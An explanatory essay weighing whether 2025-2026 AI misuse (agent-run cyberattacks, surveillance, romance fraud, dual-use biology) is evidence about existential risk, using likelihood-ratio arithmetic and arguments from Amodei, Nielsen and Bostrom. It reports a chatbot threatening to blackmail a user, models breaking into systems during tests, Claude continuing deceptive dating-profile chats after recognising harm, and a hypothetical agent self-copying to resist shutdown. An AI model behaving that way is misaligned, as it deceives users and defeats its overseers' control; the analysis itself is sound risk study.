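# Whether present-day AI misuse tells us anything about existential risk from advanced AI

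## What it means for present misuse to be informative

AI systems that write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks by themselves, have been in everyday use since 2022. Criminals and state-backed groups use them for fraud, cyberattacks and surveillance, and some people have sought their help with research that could lead to biological weapons. Over the same period, many AI researchers have warned that much more capable systems could one day kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Cases of misuse can be counted now, but no such catastrophe has happened. How much the cases should change a person's mind about the catastrophe depends on what that person wants to learn from them and how surprising they were.

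### Terms

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. For instance, a swindler might have a chatbot write love letters to lonely pensioners. Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot easily stop. An example would be an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) that kept copying itself to new machines while its operators tried to shut it down.

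Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose trainers always put a coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent was misaligned but harmed no one. Misalignment is a trait of a system, while loss of control is an event that need not follow from it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers might still control an unaligned system if their safety measures are good enough.

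The other two terms describe the size of the harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a national or global scale from which humanity could recover, such as a cyberattack that leaves a large country without power for a month. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic with no survivors would be a clear example. Misuse and loss of control could each, in principle, cause harm of either size. They can also combine, since a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control.

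Writers disagree about how severe an event must be to count as "loss of control". For Bengio and colleagues, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A fairly modest accident could meet that description. We can ask whether small cases of loss of control foreshadow large ones only under this broader definition, because the strict one rules out small cases. Even the strict definition does not imply extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for irreversible outcomes of varying severity, some of which people would survive.

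### Probability, route and defences

People might study past AI misuse to learn how likely a catastrophe is, how it would happen, or which defences would work. The same evidence can be useful for answering one of these questions and nearly worthless for the others.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, observes that individuals, organised criminals and states all routinely carry out cyberattacks, while biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare. This is partly because the rarer attacks require materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution as well as knowledge, and an attacker has to get them all without anyone noticing. The record of past attacks therefore shows which kinds are already within many people's reach, but it does not give a probability of catastrophe. It may even be misleading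 about which attacks will be within reach in the future, because, according to the essay, missing knowledge holds attackers back most in the case of biological weapons, and an AI system could supply that knowledge.

Evidence about defences is also hard to generalise, because a defence that works against one threat may not work against another. If a company's staff catch a gang misusing its chatbot and close the gang's accounts, that is decent evidence that monitoring accounts works against people who rent access to a model, but hardly evidence that monitoring would work against a system that hid its own actions, or against someone running a freely downloadable model at home. A defence against one threat can also make another worse. According to the same essay, restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties may reduce misuse but may also help a small group gather power, which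 the essay includes among the ways things could go badly.

People easily confuse the probability of a risk with the strength of the evidence for it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight traits that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence, and they stress that the phrase grades the evidence and does not estimate how likely the event is. None of the studies gave strong reason to think its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They add that, for the most dangerous traits, no responsible researcher may be able to run a realistic test. The evidence might then stay weak even if the danger were large. The review covers only systems available by mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

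### How far an observation should move an estimate

The usual tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To update a starting credence (degree of belief), one expresses it as odds and multiplies by the ratio. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then observes something that had a probability of 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 9 and the credence rises to about 11%. An observation with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05 would instead give a ratio of 6, which would change the odds to 6 to 9 and raise the credence to 40%. The second observation has a larger effect, even though it was much less likely than the first if the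 danger is real, because the change in the odds depends only on the ratio. Misuse that every side expected therefore changes the credence little, however badly it hurts its victims.

The credence would have changed more if the observation with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 had not turned up. The ratio would then have been 0.1 ÷ 0.2, and the credence should have fallen from 10% to about 5%. People who say that present misuse proves nothing should probably grant that it would have been reassuring if nobody had managed to misuse AI.

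Many weak observations can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but cases of misuse mostly aren't. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the credence from 10% to about 27%. But once a hundred gangs have used chatbots for fraud, everyone expects another gang to do the same, whether or not they are worried about existential risk, so the next case has a ratio of almost 1.

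The same arithmetic shows how evidence can change the relative likelihood of different routes to catastrophe without changing the overall probability. Suppose the 10% is split evenly between catastrophe through misuse and catastrophe through loss of control, and the two are mutually exclusive. Suppose also that an observation has a probability of 0.6 if a misuse catastrophe is coming, 0.2 if a loss-of-control catastrophe is coming, and 0.4 if neither is. After the observation, the probability of a misuse catastrophe rises from 5% to 7.5%, and the probability of a loss-of-control catastrophe falls from 5% to 2.5%. The total is still 10%, but anyone planning defences has reason to plan differently.

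People usually disagree about the denominator of the ratio, the probability of the observation in a world that is safe. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which no one had intended. They write that it is unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse. Two readers can agree on every detail of this episode and still assign it different ratios. A reader who thinks that even a perfectly safe future would begin with crude, badly behaved chatbots will put the ratio near 1 and treat the episode as almost no evidence. Another will put it higher because they think competent engineers on a safe path would not have released such a chatbot.

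### How the question arose

Researchers forecast the misuse of AI well before it was documented. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) looked about five years ahead and predicted three changes. Attacks would become cheaper, so more people could mount them against more targets. New attacks would appear that humans could not practically carry out unaided. Attacks would also tend to be more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. The report did not cover accidents.

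AI misuse was expected to grow along with ordinary use, much as criminals and authoritarian governments took up electricity, software and computer networks once everyone else had. Even someone who finds talk of extinction silly could accept that reasoning. The mere arrival of AI-assisted crime was therefore close to certain whether or not advanced AI poses an existential risk, which puts its likelihood ratio close to 1. A case that exceeded the forecast, in its scale or in how little skill it took, would deserve more weight.

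In their conclusion, Brundage and colleagues looked further ahead. They suggested that highly capable systems that took little expertise to use might have a "just add your own goals" property, which could let whoever directed them do damage of unprecedented kinds and scale. This is an early version of the idea that catastrophe is the extreme case of misuse, and in 2018 they offered it as a conjecture.

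Five years later the emphasis moved from misuse to extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It did not include an explanation of how AI could cause extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use among the "immediate" risks and said that future systems might threaten human existence, which separated the two from the start.

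Critics soon complained that the statement distracted from harms already under way. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. If he is right, every credence in the worked example above, from 5% to 40%, is far above the level at which the danger deserves attention, and it would be more useful to learn about the route or the defences from present misuse.

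Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future harms have common roots. They argued that nobody knows how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, and that competition pushes companies and agencies to deploy them without enough checks. Their argument implies that work on today's harms would also help defend against tomorrow's, but it only partly fits misuse. Their main examples are unintended harms, such as the Dutch tax authority's wrongful fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. Weak accountability may well explain why a swindler can get hold of a powerful chatbot, but unreliable behaviour doesn't explain the harm, because the chatbot does what he intends when it writes his letters.

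*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some evidence on the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people saw headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a later, larger experiment did not reproduce the drop. However, the critics were mostly worried about where legislators and funders put their time and money, and a survey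 taken just after people read five headlines can't settle that.

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about attention. Whether it is right doesn't settle whether present misuse is evidence about catastrophe. For example, talk of extinction could crowd out work on fraud even if fraud were excellent evidence of extinction risk.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported for the Associated Press that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had said publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention. One of them, Jacob Coxon,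 put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Anthropic had also just disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and dangerous biological research, and over the summer several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. People who had argued mostly about forecasts in 2023 now had incidents of both misuse and apparent loss of control to argue over, but Veiga noted that there was still no consensus on how likely a catastrophe was.

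### Three views

Views on what the incidents mean fall roughly into three camps, though many people draw on more than one. Some hold that a catastrophe would be present misuse on a larger scale, or the accumulation of many smaller harms, so today's cases are early examples of the same problem. Others hold that existential risk differs in kind, because it has a different cause or needs different defences, so we could learn almost nothing about the main danger from a long list of frauds and break-ins. A third group holds that present misuse is itself the risk to prepare for, whether or not something worse follows.

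## The record of AI misuse in 2025 and 2026

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies whose models people misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all employ investigators who look for harmful accounts, close them and publish some of the cases. The most detailed collection is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, which means secretly training one model on the answers of another company's model.

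### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets. The attackers had set up Claude, the company's AI model, as an agent that could carry an intrusion from one stage to the next. It needed human input at only a few key moments, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru, Moix and Klein report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) that the attackers got into government and critical-infrastructure systems in several countries.

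By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. The table compares the 2025 campaign with four later ones.

| Attacker | Targets | Scale | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored group (November 2025) | Governments and critical infrastructure | About 30 targets | People stepped in at a few key moments |
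| Russian-speaking spies | Ukrainian and European governments, drone makers | More than 20 organisations | Much of the work ran automatically, but people made each targeting decision |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Companies and government agencies | About 50 organisations | Research and information-gathering ran unattended, while people took part in the break-ins |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Companies holding customer data | About 200 organisations reached through one supplier | AI agents did nearly all the work in that case |
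| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | Agents worked with little supervision |

In all of these operations, people made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The attackers relied on techniques already familiar to defenders, but used them faster and against more victims at once.

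Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the account holders used AI to write malicious software, which is preparation for an attack. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Agents that ran whole campaigns were probably still the exception in early 2026.

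The researchers also scored each account holder's risk from 0 to 100, combining the threat the person seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack would succeed, so the rise doesn't show that successful attacks became 1.7 times as common.

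Google and OpenAI have reported broadly similar activity. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, describes a shift from early experiments to use on an "industrial scale". Google also announced that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a tool that it believed AI had developed to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the tool first. OpenAI's reports are less dramatic. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from October, describes a scam network that used AI to make its existing routines more efficient, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, notes that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

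### Surveillance, propaganda, fraud and weapons

In the largest surveillance case in Anthropic's report, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a monitoring platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not shut the platform down because it runs on the agency's own computers with a different model. In other cases, Chinese and Iranian security bodies used Claude to compile files on dissidents, religious leaders and members of diaspora communities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat investigations, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

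Most influence operations published a lot of text but reached few readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of the ones Anthropic identified got little response from real people. Anthropic placed the campaign in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade how far propaganda spreads. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category, mainly because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August appears to have reached only small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

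OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a more successful campaign, a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research centre. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operation's reach cannot all be credited to AI. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

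The harm that AI misuse does to ordinary people is easiest to see in fraud. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these fake profiles talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio hired people for the video calls, which Claude could not make. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI also banned accounts that criminals in Cambodia had used for romance fraud, fake investments and scams impersonating police.

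Anthropic reported on conventional weapons for the first time, describing six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of human software engineers for several missile projects and test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

### Campaigns run by one person

Anthropic's main claim about the period is that individuals now run campaigns that would have required skilled teams a year earlier. The French-speaking activist and the consultant in Mali are its best examples. The study of banned accounts also provides some support. In it, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor guide to their skill.

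I would put more weight on the labour half of this claim than on the skill half.

 

Anthropic's investigators judged that a team would once have been necessary, but they had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. An attacker working alone may also be skilled. The two undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The extortion gang was known for large data thefts. These cases are good evidence that AI can replace labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace expertise. However, Guru and colleagues saw more low-skilled and mid-skilled attackers using AI for live operations in the second half of their study.

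Brundage and colleagues forecast much the same pattern in 2018, so its arrival is weak evidence about existential risk. The speed was perhaps less predictable. About six months after Anthropic disclosed a state-backed campaign run largely by an AI agent, a lone activist used similar methods. That is a reason to doubt that dangerous abilities will stay with governments for years.

### Biological research

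In biology, investigators often can't tell whether a case is misuse. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It banned the users' accounts and did not name the institutions or countries.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's automatic filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the service that had relayed the request, but the service's operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters had limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic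 judged that the models had given mainly clerical help.

The other three cases concerned venoms, toxins and relatives of the smallpox virus, and Claude helped with most of what the researchers asked. Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of mass killing, but these researchers were trained scientists whose projects had plausible medical aims. Claude had already provided much of the help by the time Anthropic eventually closed the accounts, although news reports said that Anthropic had "blocked" the efforts.

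Anthropic could not establish what the research was for because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Even the scientists doing such research may not know its purpose. Thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In an interview for Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

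The researchers' efforts to hide their location are ambiguous too. Anthropic does not offer its models in their countries, so a scientist there with peaceful aims would have had to do the same. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Anthropic, by contrast, does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, or take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. If misuse requires a deliberate attempt to cause harm, none of the five cases is confirmed misuse.

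### Trials with novices

All five cases involved scientists, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon. Researchers have studied that question with controlled trials meant to measure uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with an AI system than with the other tools they have. Since letting participants cause harm would be unethical, the researchers test whether AI makes beginners better at related tasks.

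*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

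The people with AI did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. A non-significant result was therefore 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and, assuming the usual threshold for significance, about 95% likely if AI made no difference, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should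 still put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives a ratio of about 0.28 and a chance of about 22%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from those models but poor evidence against a moderate one.

AI helped far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025, were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive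 information despite the safeguards. Two weaknesses of the study are that participants knew which group they were in and that a few found some of the test questions online.

The two results are compatible if beginners mainly lack practical skill. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, assumes that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also finds mixed evidence overall and suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

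A newer trial adds little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the AI developer Reflection had a small number of novices write plans for producing a dangerous virus, with help from either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material help. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, and comparing two AI models can't show how much either one adds to an ordinary internet search.

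The age of the models matters as much as the size of the trials. The Active Site participants used models that were well over a year old by December 2026, and Anthropic's assessment of its own models had since changed. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its models would contribute to known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low but with substantial uncertainty. By September, the company said it could no longer rule out that its latest models would meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research.

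### What the record leaves out

Anthropic's September report, with cases up to August 2026, does not attribute any mass-casualty attack to help from Claude. The report covers only one company's users, so it doesn't establish that no such attack has happened anywhere. A developer can see what people ask its model, but often not what they do afterwards, and it can't see what they ask other models. The Malian surveillance platform and the rerouted biology requests both continued where Anthropic couldn't observe them. Distillation further limits what developers can see, because a model trained on another's outputs can acquire its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has measured to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day.

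Other biases push the opposite way. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical, so readers who treat them as a representative sample will overestimate how capable the average offender is. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the report, as WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* points out, and an account of dangerous users it caught may make its models look powerful and its safeguards effective. Outsiders can't check the biological cases because Anthropic withheld identifying details.

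Developers' interventions make the record of harm hard to interpret. If a company shuts down a propaganda network before it finds an audience, nobody learns whether it would have found one. A low count of serious harms might mean that the attackers were ineffective or that the defences worked. The difference matters when similar models are free to download, because developers can't cut off people who run the models themselves.

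The cases from 2025 and 2026 also mostly involve AI systems weaker than the best ones that existed at the time. People in Anthropic's cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. Stronger safeguards probably account for some of this, and the public has no access to Mythos. People did want access to restricted models, and one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

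## The view that catastrophe would be present misuse on a larger scale

Some people think a catastrophe would have the same cause as the frauds and break-ins of 2025 and 2026: someone deliberately using an AI system to do harm. In their view, somebody might use a very capable system to commit one enormous crime, such as releasing an engineered plague, or the damage from thousands of smaller crimes might build up until society could no longer recover.

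### Motive and ability

Killing a very large number of people takes both the desire and the ability, and hardly anyone today has both. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could make and release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to murder strangers is more likely to be a disturbed loner who could get a gun but not run a laboratory. Famous exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician turned bomber who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Neither used a disease that spreads from person to person, and Amodei thinks they could not have made one.

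A future AI system could supply the missing ability by guiding an ordinary person through months of difficult work and helping whenever something goes wrong. A loner would then no longer need a doctorate to carry out an attack. Amodei does not expect an attack as soon as this becomes possible, and says he would bet against it. He worries that millions of people would have the option for several years, and that one of them would eventually take it.

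Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against this argument. Amodei replies that only able people succeed at hard attacks, so the attackers we know about will be able even if most people who wanted to attack were not. This point about selection is sound, but it also means that the history of successful attacks can't show how many unskilled people would try if attacks became easy. Amodei's evidence on that is school shootings, which take little skill, but they also take much less patience than making a weapon in a laboratory.

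The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause a catastrophe but lacked the competence to do it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recounts that the cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and that its leaders had moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. One historian estimated that the police found enough nerve gas to kill over four million people. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. Nielsen worries that AI would make far more competence available to groups like this.

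Nielsen thinks the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task, is the power it confers, whoever uses it. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be a disaster in the hands of a doomsday cult. He thinks the usual debate is wrong to focus on whether such a system would go rogue, because people who find that far-fetched then dismiss the whole danger. Companies can train their own systems to refuse harmful requests, but he expects armies, open-source groups and people who dislike any limit on knowledge to build systems that don't. He even thinks that research on making AI do what its developers intend could be counterproductive, because it makes powerful systems easier to sell and so speeds up their arrival.

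He counts a rogue system as one more way for the same power to do damage, and says "emphatically" that he is not arguing that the danger is misuse rather than loss of control. If he is right, people should look at present misuse to see how fast power is spreading, and it matters less whether a human or a machine gave the orders.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nielsen's argument rests on an older one by the philosopher Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

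Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He asks what would have happened if the physicists of the 1930s had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have rid the world of glass and metal, and they could not have kept the secret for long, because students would have rediscovered it. Extortionists, nihilists and people with a grievance would have destroyed many cities, so it was lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make.

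Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop people before they act, no global body can reliably settle problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

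The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same five people could spend the year making a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Amodei worries more about biology than about cyberattacks for roughly the same reason, since cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people.

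Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) was sceptical that the world is moving towards anything like easy nukes, and warned about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Cases of AI misuse can't settle their disagreement, because whether a cheap, civilisation-ending weapon is possible depends on physics and biology. But the cases can show how quickly ordinary people get access to whatever weapons are possible.

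### How the risk grows with the number of people

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. It argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, so if AI assistants multiplied that number by a hundred, the risk would rise about a hundredfold. One person is enough to cause such a pandemic, and one reckless decision could be enough as well, for example if a research team released a model that was good at biology and anyone could then adapt it.

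Suppose, for illustration, that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. Each person then has a 0.9999 chance of not causing one, and the chance that none of *n* people causes one is 0.9999ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
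|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

The bottom row has more people than the top row, but none of them is individually more dangerous. While the risk is small, it is roughly proportional to the number of people, as Hendrycks and colleagues say. It then levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently of one another, that people who gain the ability are as willing to use it as those who already had it, and that defences stay the same.

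Murderers copy each other, so their decisions are not independent. Amodei notes that serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the following two decades, with no new technology to explain the change. Suppose the wish to start a plague followed similar fashions, absent in nine years out of ten and ten times stronger than average in the tenth. With 10,000 able people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a randomly chosen year would drop from 63% to about 10%. The average number of attacks would stay the same, but about ten would come in the same year, when hospitals and police were already struggling with the first.

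Independence can also fail because nobody knows the true rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or practically zero, the ten-year risk from 10,000 people is about 50%. The near-certainty in the table comes from treating a guessed rate as known.

The assumption of constant willingness conflicts with the history of biology so far. If all 30,000 of the people whom Hendrycks and colleagues mention could cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, there would be about three catastrophes a year. There have been none. If there had been 30,000 such people for five years, even a yearly rate of 1 in 50,000 would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no attack, so the true rate for these people is probably lower still. This limit is rough, because many people who can create a new pathogen probably couldn't make one that causes a pandemic. It also covers only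 people who already have the ability, and if Amodei is right that they are unusually unwilling to kill, their restraint is poor evidence about everyone else.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that the people AI would help most might not want to use it to spread disease. A disease could infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at particular victims. Preparing an attack might also take more patience than most disturbed people have. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change for any reason or none, and because ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to put in a great deal of time and effort.

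Most of the people in Anthropic's cases wanted money, secrets, influence or control over others. Those aims give them no reason to want a plague, and fraud depends on living victims. Thousands of cases of fraud are therefore good evidence that AI is spreading abilities among people willing to break the law, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people want to kill on a huge scale.

AI might also strengthen the wish to do harm. Several leaders in threat assessment, the work of spotting people who may be planning violence, told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can speed up violent thinking as well as planning. Technical information can make such people feel powerful. OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm, and the warnings are professional judgements, not measured rates. If the warnings are right, willingness would rise along with ability, and the table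 would underestimate the effect of giving more people access.

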